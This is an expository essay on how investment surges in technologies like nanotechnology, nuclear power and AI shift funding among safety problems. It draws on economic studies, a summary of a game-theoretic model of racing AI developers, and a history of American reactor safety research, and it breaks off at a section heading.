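# How investment surges shape which safety problems a technology field works on

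## What an investment surge is and how safety work is counted

An investment surge is a period of a few years in which the capital invested in a technology rises several-fold. Nuclear power had one in the 1960s, when American utilities ordered dozens of reactors. Gene therapy had one in the 1990s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is in one now. During a surge, companies hire fast, race each other and commit to deadlines. Safety work is the research, engineering, testing and oversight that companies, universities and regulators do to find out how a technology might hurt people and to prevent that harm. The question is whether safety work shrinks, grows or shifts to different problems when investment surges.

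An investment surge can reduce safety work or increase it. Crowding out is a fall in safety work, or in work on one safety problem, because money, people or time move to something else. For example, a toxicologist may leave a government laboratory for a start-up's product group, and her study of long-term effects may stop. Crowding in is a rise in safety work because the surge brings money, people or pressure for it, as when a start-up that could not afford a toxicologist last year hires three this year. Both can happen in one field at the same time. Both terms apply only when the surge caused the change. Safety work can also fall during a boom because somebody has solved the problem, or rise because of an accident that would have happened anyway. Economists have looked for crowding out and crowding in using statistics on booms and competition, but histories of single technologies show more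 clearly which problems received more work and which received less.

### Level, share and composition

People who argue about whether a boom is good or bad for safety are often talking about different quantities. One is the level of safety work, meaning the absolute amount, and the other is its share, meaning that amount as a fraction of all work in the field. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, including $10 million on safety, and a few years into a surge it spends $1,000 million, including $50 million on safety. The level has risen fivefold, but the share has fallen from 10 percent to 5.

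Safety spending rose in this example, so it hasn't been crowded out yet, but all other spending rose faster, from $90 million to $950 million. Whether safety's lower share is a concern depends on the hazard. Testing whether a certain powder scars the lungs costs about the same whether ten firms sell it or a thousand, so the amount spent on safety matters more than its share. But if every new product needs its own test, the necessary work grows with the field. With ten times as many products and five times the safety money, there is half as much safety money for each product.

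Safety work can also be measured by its composition, meaning how it is divided among problems. Suppose $4 million of the original $10 million went to the long-term effects of exposure, but only $2 million of the later $50 million does. Spending on long-term effects has halved while total safety spending has grown fivefold. If the missing money or people went to other tasks, this is crowding out of one problem, and neither the level nor the share of safety work as a whole shows it.

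### Who gains from solving a safety problem

Companies have a reason to pay for safety work on problems that would stop them from getting a product approved, licensing it or selling it. If a drug damages the liver in the first week of a trial, the trial stops and there is nothing to sell. A company with new money and a launch date will spend heavily on solving such a problem.

A company has less reason to prevent a delayed harm, which appears long after the product is sold or the trial has ended. If a cancer develops after fifteen years, the early investors may be gone and the company dissolved. A company has even less reason to prevent a shared harm, which falls mostly on people other than the company and its customers, or on the whole industry's reputation. The company that prevents a shared harm pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit.

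Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, offers a good example of a shared harm. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, describes a German company's recall of Magic Nano, an aerosol sealant for glass and tile, after users reported breathing problems and some were hospitalized. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, but newspapers kept citing it as a warning about nanotechnology, and firms with no connection to the product shared the bad press. A single firm also cannot easily pay for the research that would settle such worries. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that industry had a financial stake in preventing harm, but that many of the open questions were too general for industry to handle alone.

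These categories depend on rules as much as on biology or physics. If a regulator makes fifteen years of patient follow-up a condition of approval, part of a delayed harm becomes a problem that blocks approval. A court that awards large damages can have a similar effect on a harm to bystanders.

This gives a prediction to test against nuclear power, gene therapy, self-driving cars and AI. During a surge, companies will fund work on problems that block approval or sale, and neglect delayed and shared harms until an accident, a regulator or a lawsuit forces them to act. The prediction could be wrong, because companies with plenty of money might study long-term effects voluntarily. It's also possible that the same harms are just as underfunded in lean years, in which case the surge is not to blame, or that a shortage of funds does more damage than a boom.

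### Four routes from money to safety work

A surge can change safety work through budgets, hiring, deadlines, and control of data and publication. Budgets are the most visible. Whoever divides the new money may give safety a fixed percentage, a fixed sum, or whatever is left over.

Hiring is slower and can matter more, since money buys little research if nobody is trained to do it. In an inventory of US government projects from 2005, Maynard found 24 that dealt with the effects of engineered nanomaterials on the lungs, five on the skin, two each on the central nervous system and the cardiovascular system, and none on the gut, although companies were already selling nanomaterials in food and supplements. Maynard wondered whether anyone had weighed the relative risks, or whether lung toxicologists were simply more active in the field. If they were, the available specialists determined which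 risks were studied.

A team that must ship a product in one year can't wait for a two-year test, so it runs shorter ones. About a third of the consumer products in the Project's nanotechnology inventory were meant to be eaten or used on the skin, and according to Maynard, few had been the subject of independent research into their specific risks before they reached the market. A deadline set by a regulator can instead encourage testing, because a company that can't launch without a test result has a strong reason to get the test done early.

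Who can study a problem depends on who controls the data and what gets published. Maynard noted that estimates of global nanomaterial tonnage were rough guesses because validated figures were commercially confidential. Outside scientists who don't know how much of a substance factories make will struggle to estimate how much of it people breathe. A boom moves more of the relevant facts inside companies. It can also fund better measurements than any university could make, but outside scientists can use them only if the companies release them.

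### A disputed count: nanotechnology, 2005 to 2010

All of this assumes that safety work can be measured, and the best-documented attempt to measure it, in nanotechnology, ended in a long dispute. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates nanotechnology research across US federal agencies, began in 2001. According to White House figures, federal spending on the field nearly tripled in five years, from $464 million in 2001 to $1,301 million in 2006, though the later sum includes more than $110 million that Congress had earmarked outside the program's plan.

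Estimates of how much federal nanotechnology money went to risk research depended on the definition used. Officials first spoke of $100 million a year, then adopted a stricter definition. In its budget document for 2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2005) gave approximately $39 million for work directed primarily at environmental, health and safety questions. It published no list of projects, so the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts had set up in 2005, compiled its own. Its director, David Rejeski, complained in EHS Today's *Thinktank Unveils Web Site, Inventory of Nanotech EHS Funding* (2005) that people had been "batting numbers like a tennis ball back and forth over a net." For 2005, the Project counted $30.6 million for all research with some bearing on risk, and $10.8 million, about 1 percent of the federal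 nanotechnology budget, for research specifically about the risks of engineered nanomaterials.

The difference mattered because Congress was deciding whether to spend more. The American Institute of Physics reported that at a hearing in November 2005, Richard Denison of Environmental Defense asked for at least $100 million a year. Clayton Teague of the Initiative's coordination office called the current amount adequate, given the funding available.

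The two sides' written rules were almost the same, but different people applied them. The Initiative counted "efforts whose primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks" to health and the environment from nanotechnology. The Project sorted research into four grades of relevance, and its top grade covered work "specifically and explicitly focused" on health, environmental or safety implications, including programs where most of the work fitted that description. For the Initiative's count, agencies classified their own projects and reported totals, while the Project's staff read the published abstracts one by one. The Initiative's exact figure was $38.5 million, and the Project's was $10.8 million. More than three quarters of the gap came from the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic science. The Initiative credited it with $24 million of risk research, while the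 Project credited it with $2.5 million.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, then checked the official number. *Better Guidance Is Needed to Ensure Accurate Reporting of Federal Research* (2008) covers the 119 projects that five agencies had reported for fiscal year 2006. GAO's auditors decided that 22 of them, worth about $6.5 million, did not fit the Initiative's own rule. Twenty of the 22 belonged to the National Science Foundation. Many were attempts to use nanotechnology to clean polluted soil or filter water, not studies of its effects on the environment. The government had a separate heading for environmental uses until 2004. The error arose because program managers moved the projects to the nearest remaining heading when that one was dropped. GAO's corrected total was $30.5 million, much closer to the Initiative's figure than to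 the Project's.

In February 2008 the government published a still larger number. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* lists 246 projects for the same year, worth $68 million. Maynard graded them and found 62 highly relevant, worth about $13 million. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* presented the result as evidence that the federal figures were substantially inflated. The charge was partly unfair, because the fivefold gap compares a strict count with a deliberately broad one. The strategy document states that its list is wider than the yearly budget figure because it also includes measurement research and the toxicity testing inside medical projects.

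| Who counted | What counted as risk research | Fiscal 2006 | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nanotechnology Initiative, strategy | Risk research plus supporting measurement and medical work | $68 million | 5.2% |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative, budget | Primary purpose is to understand and address risk | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| GAO | The budget rule, checked project by project at five agencies | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
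| Maynard, the Project's own inventory | Highly relevant only | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
| Maynard, the Initiative's list | Highly relevant only | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

The strict counts also have weaknesses. Maynard's annex gives no dollar amount for more than a dozen of the projects it grades as highly relevant, so the $12.8 million may be low, although some of those projects may have received nothing in 2006. The second-largest item on the same list is a $948,159 program on border asthma, presumably included because the method admitted research on nanoparticles from any source. Much of the dispute was over whether to count the next grade down, research on applications with substantial relevance to risk. With that grade included, the Project's own inventory totals $37.8 million, almost exactly the official budget figure.

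In the invented field, safety's share halved over a whole surge. In nanotechnology, estimates of that share for a single year differed fivefold only because different people applied different counting rules. Comparing one counter's figure with a later figure from another therefore gives almost no evidence of a trend, and counts of AI papers by topic have the same problem. A series from one counter is safer. GAO's *Improved Performance Information Needed for Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2012) tracks the official budget figure for safety research from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, when it was about 5 percent of federal nanotechnology funding. Safety's share of that funding also rose over the period. GAO could not tell whether 18 percent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were mainly about risk, and it found that agencies did not always report comparable data.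 But the proportion of doubtful projects had been about the same in 2006, so looser labeling probably does not explain the rise. Hearings and critical inventories came before the rise and may have caused some of it, which would make it crowding in.

Those who counted the research came closer to agreeing on what it covered. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research* (2005) reports that of 161 risk-related projects in the Project's first inventory, 15 concerned physical injury at work and only two were highly relevant to long-term exposure. Carbon materials received about $6.3 million of the $7.9 million that Maynard traced to six classes of material, but only 34 percent of the consumer products using those classes contained carbon materials, while 30 percent contained silver. Even the official list, which counted generously, has just five projects on how much nanomaterial people and the environment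 encounter, worth $1.1 million of the $68 million. The National Nanotechnology Initiative judged the research well distributed. It had an argument for going slowly in some areas, because certain studies have to wait for results or methods from others. For example, nobody can measure what workers inhale without instruments that detect it, although workers were already handling the materials.

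## What economists have found about booms, competition and safety

Counts like GAO's can show that safety research grew, but not whether an investment surge caused the growth. To find causes, economists compare many companies that had more or less money for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies generally do not track safety spending, according to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), so most studies count injuries, accidents or bankruptcies instead. Some studies link accidents to a shortage of money, while others link them to good times. Whether a safety measure takes money or time explains much of this apparent conflict.

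### Start-ups that begin in a boom

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, and they invest far more in some years than in others. The usual complaint is that they back worse companies in busy years. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) considered another possibility, that they back riskier ones. Both kinds of company fail more often, but a risky company that succeeds should be worth more than an ordinary success, while a bad company should be worth less even if it survives.

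One study followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2004, tracking them until the end of 2010. It measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first money in the same quarter. A start-up from a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, against 20 percent for one from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). But among the companies that later went public, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they did so. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Individual investors changed their own choices over the cycle, so an influx of inexperienced investors can't explain the whole pattern.

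A hot market might simply coincide with the arrival of a risky new technology, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for money that reached venture capital for other reasons. Pension funds and university endowments often set one budget for private equity, which includes both venture funds and leveraged buyout funds. Buyout funds borrow to buy established companies, such as manufacturers, so the amount they raise probably has little to do with the prospects of new inventions. Using an instrumental variable method, the researchers predicted venture activity from how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, then studied only the predicted part. The link between busy quarters and risky start-ups became stronger, which suggests that plentiful money itself changes which companies get started.

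These findings don't measure safety. Bankruptcy mainly hurts investors and employees, and a novel product is not necessarily dangerous. But nobody has cataloged the hazards of a product without a track record, so a boom that favors novel products probably raises more safety questions per dollar invested. Bankruptcy also makes it more likely that nobody will study a delayed harm, although many of the failed start-ups never sold anything that could hurt anyone.

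In a bust, the mix of companies shifts the other way. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched venture investments with 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. During recessions, venture-backed companies applied for fewer patents relative to other companies in the same technical field, and the quality of their patents also fell. The decline came from early-stage companies, whose recession patents were less original and had weaker links to basic science. Early-stage deals fell by about 30 percent on average in recessions, while late-stage deals hardly changed. Because the fall in deals was similar across industries, Howell and colleagues concluded that a shortage of capital played a crucial role, though they accept that good opportunities also become scarcer in some recessions.

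Patents do not measure safety, and the researchers did not sort them by whether an invention made a product safer. But a young company with a safer design or a new instrument for detecting a hazard depends on the same early-stage money as other young companies, so some safety work probably stops when that money disappears.

### When companies run short of money

One source of evidence that a lack of money causes accidents is the airline industry. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had an accident rate 7.4 percent lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents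 per million departures.

This estimate is imprecise because airline accidents are rare. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it hard to attribute the whole result to consistently bad managers, who might both lose money and neglect maintenance. The effect was strongest among small airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. One of her explanations is that federal inspectors may leave large airlines less freedom to cut safety. If so, strict regulation can keep a company's finances from affecting its safety.

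Cohn and Wardlaw studied the same question across American companies in general. They matched injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries per hour worked rose by 5.6 percent the next year. That is a larger effect than earlier researchers had estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so injuries were probably not causing the debt.

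A heavily indebted company may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash without directly changing the danger of the work. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, which gave a windfall to companies with such profits. When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due lost cash. And when oil prices rose, oil companies had more to spend at their non-oil plants. In each case, injuries moved in the opposite direction from cash. The estimates imply that extra cash flow worth about 15 percent of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

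Each of these tests has a weakness. The exposed plants in the oil test belonged to only 19 companies, and in the credit test the companies with loans falling due already differed from the rest. But the three events affected mostly different companies, and it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would produce the same result in all of them. Filer and Golbe (2003), by contrast, found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that the 2003 study's sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

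Safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and skipping a repair rarely leads to a serious accident. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries to ordinary employees increase after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control.

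These findings support one of the alternatives to the prediction about surges, that a shortage of money does more damage than a boom. They do not settle the matter, because an investment surge gives companies a reason to hurry as well as cash.

### When prices boom

Researchers can use mining to separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of hurrying. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines from 1983 to 2015 in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. World markets set the prices of the 16 metals in the data, including copper, gold and uranium, and no single American mine can move them. A jump in the price of copper is therefore a boom that the copper mine did not cause.

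Their model divides safety measures into those that mainly cost money, such as better equipment, and those that take time away from production, such as training, rest, and shutting down a machine for maintenance. A higher metal price makes the first kind easier to afford but the second kind more expensive, because the ore lost during each hour of training is worth more. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

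In the data, the cost of lost time was larger. A 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. If the same relationship held for a 50 percent rise, injuries per worker would go up by about 6 percent. Government inspectors, who visit on a regular schedule, also found 0.13 percent more violations for each 1 percent rise in price, including violations they judged highly negligent. New workers explain part of the increase in injuries, since mines hire in a boom and newcomers have more accidents. But injuries also rose among workers who had worked at the mine for more than six months.

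Charles and colleagues then looked at companies that owned several mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a copper mine, a rise in the gold price gives it more cash to spend at the copper mine without making an hour of copper production more valuable. In such cases, injuries at the copper mine fell. This fits Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier results on cash, while the rise in injuries when the price of a mine's own metal goes up fits older findings that workplace injuries increase in economic booms.

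An investment surge probably combines the two effects. The company has more cash, as the copper mine does when gold is expensive, and each month matters more, as it does when copper is expensive. A surge would then likely increase safety work that depends on things a company can buy, such as specialists, instruments and computing power. It would likely reduce safety work that has to take a long time, such as a two-year exposure study, which is hard to shorten by spending more. The mining data support this only by analogy, since they concern injuries that happen quickly and to the company's own workers.

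Pressure to meet a target may do as much harm as having too little or too much money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), cited by Charles and colleagues, found that companies that only just met investors' profit expectations had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them easily. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a similar pattern in a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. This complicates Rose's finding, because it suggests that accidents do not simply fall as profits rise. Companies in a surge often have similar targets, such as a launch date or a milestone they must reach to receive the next round of investment.

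### Racing and the quality of research

Scientists who race each other face a similar choice between speed and care. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The field suits such a study because it has objective measures of each project's quality, which few other sciences have. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records standard measures of how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data.

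Hill and Stein used what biologists already knew about each protein to predict how much interest its structure would attract. Proteins with higher predicted interest drew more competing teams, which finished the structures faster but at lower quality. To test whether the more important proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein also looked at a group of scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, importance was less strongly linked to low quality, which suggests that racing was a cause.

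The study shows that competition can lower quality even when nobody is short of money. Quality differs from safety, though, and another team can later improve a poor protein structure. The study also suggests that during a surge, teams may be least careful on the problems that attract the most teams.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, where carelessness can cause a disaster for everyone. The mathematics applies to any race of this form.

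1. Each team has a capability, a number that chance determines. In the example below it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that all goes well. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.
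5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If the other team wins safely, it gets 1 minus a number called enmity. With enmity of 0, a team does not mind losing. With enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both choose complete safety, A wins with a score of −0.3 against −0.5, there is no disaster, and B's payoff is 0.5. But if B lowers its safety level to 0.79, its score rises to −0.29 and it wins, with an expected payoff of 0.79. A then has to lower its safety level a little to get back in front, B lowers its level again, and so on.

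The undercutting stops when B no longer gains from winning. That happens when A's safety level is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so that both have a score of 0.3 and the smallest extra cut would decide the race. If B lets A win, B has a 40 percent chance of getting 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If B cuts further and wins, its expected payoff is slightly below 0.2. So B stops, A wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Competition from B makes A give up more than half of its safety, even though B never gets ahead.

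With two teams that know each other's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead in capability | Enmity | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

An investment surge can change these numbers in either direction. If the money creates many similar rivals, the lead narrows. For example, when each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams but only one sixth with five. The lead widens, and the race becomes safer, if most of the money goes to one team. A bigger prize may also raise enmity, because it makes losing worse.

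Publishing progress can make a race more dangerous. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5, and neither team knows even its own capability, both teams choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety would improve their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If both capabilities are public instead, the average chance of disaster is about 42 percent. In real life, however, publishing progress may also help outsiders notice a hazard.

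The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, whereas in practice some precautions prevent delays. Only the first team to finish is rewarded, even if the second has a better product. The model includes no regulators, customers or courts, and the teams can't agree to slow down. It also treats safety as a single number, so it can predict that a race reduces safety work as a whole, but not which problems the teams will neglect.

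In ordinary markets, competition does not always reduce safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic theory while arguing for more insurance of AI developers; its author works for a company that insures AI. Where customers can see how safe a product is and can easily switch, companies may compete on safety and even spend more on it than is efficient. The incentives are weaker when the people harmed are not customers, or when safety research is a large upfront cost. If ten companies split a market that one used to have, each sells less and earns less from such research. Rivals can also copy the results without paying.

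There is little evidence from real industries. Trout notes that one study found more pollution control in industries with fewer, larger companies, but that later work contradicted it. Some organizations do pay for safety research that benefits a whole industry. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. They gain from fewer crashes whichever manufacturer sells the car, so they do not mind if every manufacturer copies the results.

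### Research that takes years to pay off

Companies may avoid slow research even when there is no race. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines trials of cancer drugs. An American patent lasts twenty years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so each additional year of trials leaves a company one year less of protected sales.

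To show that a drug extends life, researchers must usually wait until enough patients in the comparison group have died, so trials take longer when patients live longer. This may take about a year for advanced prostate cancer, but can take nine years or more for an early form of the disease. Budish and his colleagues found that companies ran fewer trials for the cancers and stages that patients survive longer, even though many of these patients could benefit. The pattern was weaker for publicly funded trials.

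The researchers tested whether early cancers get less research because they are harder to treat. They looked at blood cancers, for which regulators accept early signs of success, such as the disappearance of cancerous cells from the blood, so companies do not have to wait for deaths. Among these cancers, longer survival was not linked to less research. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the general bias against long trials.

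The study concerns the benefits of drugs, but its reasoning applies more strongly to delayed harms. A company that spends nine years looking for a late side effect may find a reason to stop selling its product, whereas finishing a nine-year trial may at least give it a product to sell.

An investment surge could make this worse, because investors who expect to sell the company quickly have no use for a result in nine years. It could also help, if it makes the company rich enough to wait. The blood cancers suggest a remedy for both cases. If scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts a late harm, and a regulator requires companies to test for it, the late harm becomes an obstacle to approval. Finding such a sign is slow too, and the whole industry benefits from it, so the research may need public money.

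### Companies that may not survive

Companies may also spend too little on preventing rare disasters, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a company owns $50 million and faces a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1,000 million of damage. A $2 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected damage is $10 million, so the precaution is worth buying for society. But the company would lose only its $50 million, so its expected loss is $0.5 million and it saves money by doing nothing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

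In more recent work, Evans and Gilpatric (2017), whose model Trout summarizes, point out that when a company fails, its owners also lose its future profits, so a company with excellent prospects has a strong reason to be careful. If the company in the example expects future profits worth $400 million, the accident would cost its owners $450 million. The expected loss is then $4.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

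A company can also fail by running out of cash, and spending on safety makes that more likely. If spending the $2 million raises the chance of running out of cash by one percentage point, that adds another $4.5 million to the cost of the precaution. The total cost of $6.5 million exceeds the $4.5 million the precaution saves, so the company skips it. Evans and Gilpatric found that companies can take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat to their survival, but that they take less care than even the simple judgment-proof model predicts when the main threat is poor profits.

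For very rare disasters, the low return on prevention will usually be a bigger threat to safety than a shortage of cash. If the accident in the example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the owners' expected loss would be only $0.45 million, so they would not pay $2 million to prevent it even if they had plenty of cash. Outsiders' losses beyond what the company owns do not affect the owners' decision.

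The theory does not predict a single effect of surges on safety. High hopes for the future make survival more valuable to firms and encourage care, while crowded markets and rapid spending make firms more likely to run out of cash. Evans and Gilpatric also caution that their main results assume that profits cluster around one typical level. That assumption does not fit well for a start-up that will either succeed hugely with one product or fail completely.

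### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies directly tests whether an investment surge changes the choice of safety problems. Cohn and Wardlaw describe the ideal experiment for workplace injuries, which would give extra money at random to one of two identical companies and then compare their injury rates. Researchers are unlikely to run such an experiment with reactors or gene therapies, but they could look for the nearest equivalent.

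To measure how funding affects safety work, economists would first need a change in funding that the field's own prospects did not cause. Investors often rush into a field because of a scientific advance, and the same advance may create new hazards or solve old ones, so a later change in safety work may have nothing to do with the money. A suitable change in funding can come from the money that buyout funds raise, a change in tax law, or a windfall in another part of the same company. The source must also affect safety work only through the funding. A rising stock market might not meet this requirement, because it could enlarge venture funds and also draw toxicologists out of government laboratories into unrelated industries. A comparison with similar companies that did not receive the extra money would help separate the effect of funding from such other effects.

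The other need is a record of safety work by problem, listing the hazard each project addressed, what it cost, how many people worked on it, and when it began and ended. The record would have to start before the surge and follow the same rules throughout to avoid the difficulties of the nanotechnology counts. It would also have to include work inside companies, where most of the new money goes.

Counting accidents can't replace such a record. The mining study could use injuries because they appear within months. A cancer that takes fifteen years to develop would leave the accident figures unchanged throughout a boom, even if all research on it had stopped. The record should also show how long studies ran and whether anyone cut them short, because spending figures alone wouldn't reveal whether research was rushed.

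Finally, a statistical test would need many cases. Charles and colleagues could compare hundreds of mines over three decades of changing prices, but a technology may have only one or two surges in its history, so researchers would have to compare companies or projects within a field. For the field as a whole, the best available evidence is whether work on a problem rose or fell when the money arrived, before an accident, a new rule or a lawsuit could explain the change.

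## Nuclear power: the reactor ordering boom and the study of cooling failures, 1963 to 1979

The history of American nuclear power comes fairly close to what such a test needs. Reactor orders surged in 1966, and no core at a large commercial plant melted until 1979. Until 1975, one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the public research on reactor safety, so its budgets show which problems gained or lost funding. But the AEC also promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants, which makes it hard to separate the boom's effects from the agency's.

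### The bandwagon market

In 1963 General Electric offered the utility Jersey Central a complete 515-megawatt nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but wanted to convince other utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Its main rival, Westinghouse, copied the offer. In *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, Walker (1992) puts the two companies' losses on such contracts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The contracts helped start a rush of orders, which one industry veteran called the "great bandwagon market."

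| Year | Reactors ordered in the US | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists four orders for 1965 instead of seven, but gives the same share of capacity.

The reactors were also getting much larger. Utilities had operated none bigger than about 200 megawatts, but manufacturers were soon selling plants of 800 and 1,000 megawatts. In the six years between the order for Oyster Creek and its opening, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. Engineers extrapolated the large designs from the small ones without waiting to see how the small ones ran. They had done the same with coal plants since the early 1950s, and it had seemed to work, but by the late 1960s it was working less well. One utility executive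 who had hoped his giant coal units would run like the old ones reported that they did not.

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee had more than four times as much work. The staff still reviewed the applications, but the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

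### When a reactor loses its water

A water-cooled reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms inside bundles of thin metal tubes, which together form the core. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat output. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so just after shutdown it still makes about 180 megawatts, compared with about 36 for a 200-megawatt plant.

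In a loss-of-coolant accident, cooling water escapes through a broken pipe or an open valve. Emergency core cooling must then replace it by spraying or flooding the core. If the new water arrives too late, the metal tubes holding the fuel overheat. The zirconium in them reacts with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen, a gas that can explode. The tubes may also swell, or become brittle and shatter, and block the cooling water's path, so the core can melt even while the pumps are running.

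Each reactor stood inside a containment building, a steel or concrete shell meant to hold in any radioactive material. Experts had been confident that a small plant's containment would hold even if the whole core melted. They lost that confidence with the larger plants, because these produced more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might now melt through the steel vessel around the core and then through the concrete floor. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under the conditions of a major accident.

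### The letter that the advisers did not send

A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed every reactor application for the AEC. In the summer of 1966 it was considering new reactors at Dresden, Illinois, and Indian Point, New York, and it asked what would happen if their cores melted. According to Walker, neither the manufacturers nor the utilities had a satisfactory answer. The committee approved both plants after the manufacturers agreed to improve the emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter asking the AEC for research on more reliable emergency cooling and on designs that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed.

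The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared that the letter would hurt the industry. The advisers held it back at the commissioners' request, and the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the advisers that the result might be too optimistic. The AEC had asked for an answer in about two months, but the task force took a year.

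The task force's findings, published in October 1967, included the first official public admission that a melted core might breach containment. The task force nevertheless judged existing emergency cooling good enough to prevent melting, although Ergen and a few others thought many of its conclusions rested on judgment rather than solid fact. It proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could withstand a melted core. The AEC issued a press release that did not indicate what the task force had found.

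The same advisers had more success with another hazard of large reactors, a rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core. When they raised it in November 1965, one manufacturer replied that the industry had reduced the chance of a massive failure to zero. The AEC still wrote detailed guidelines for making and inspecting vessels, and the mechanical engineers' professional society later adopted several of them. By July 1968 the advisers thought the vessels were much better. This was crowding in, since the size of the new reactors had led the advisers to raise the problem. But manufacturers could meet an inspection rule and keep selling reactors, whereas a rule requiring a design that could withstand a melted core would have stopped the boom, because nobody had such a design.

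### Money for the breeder

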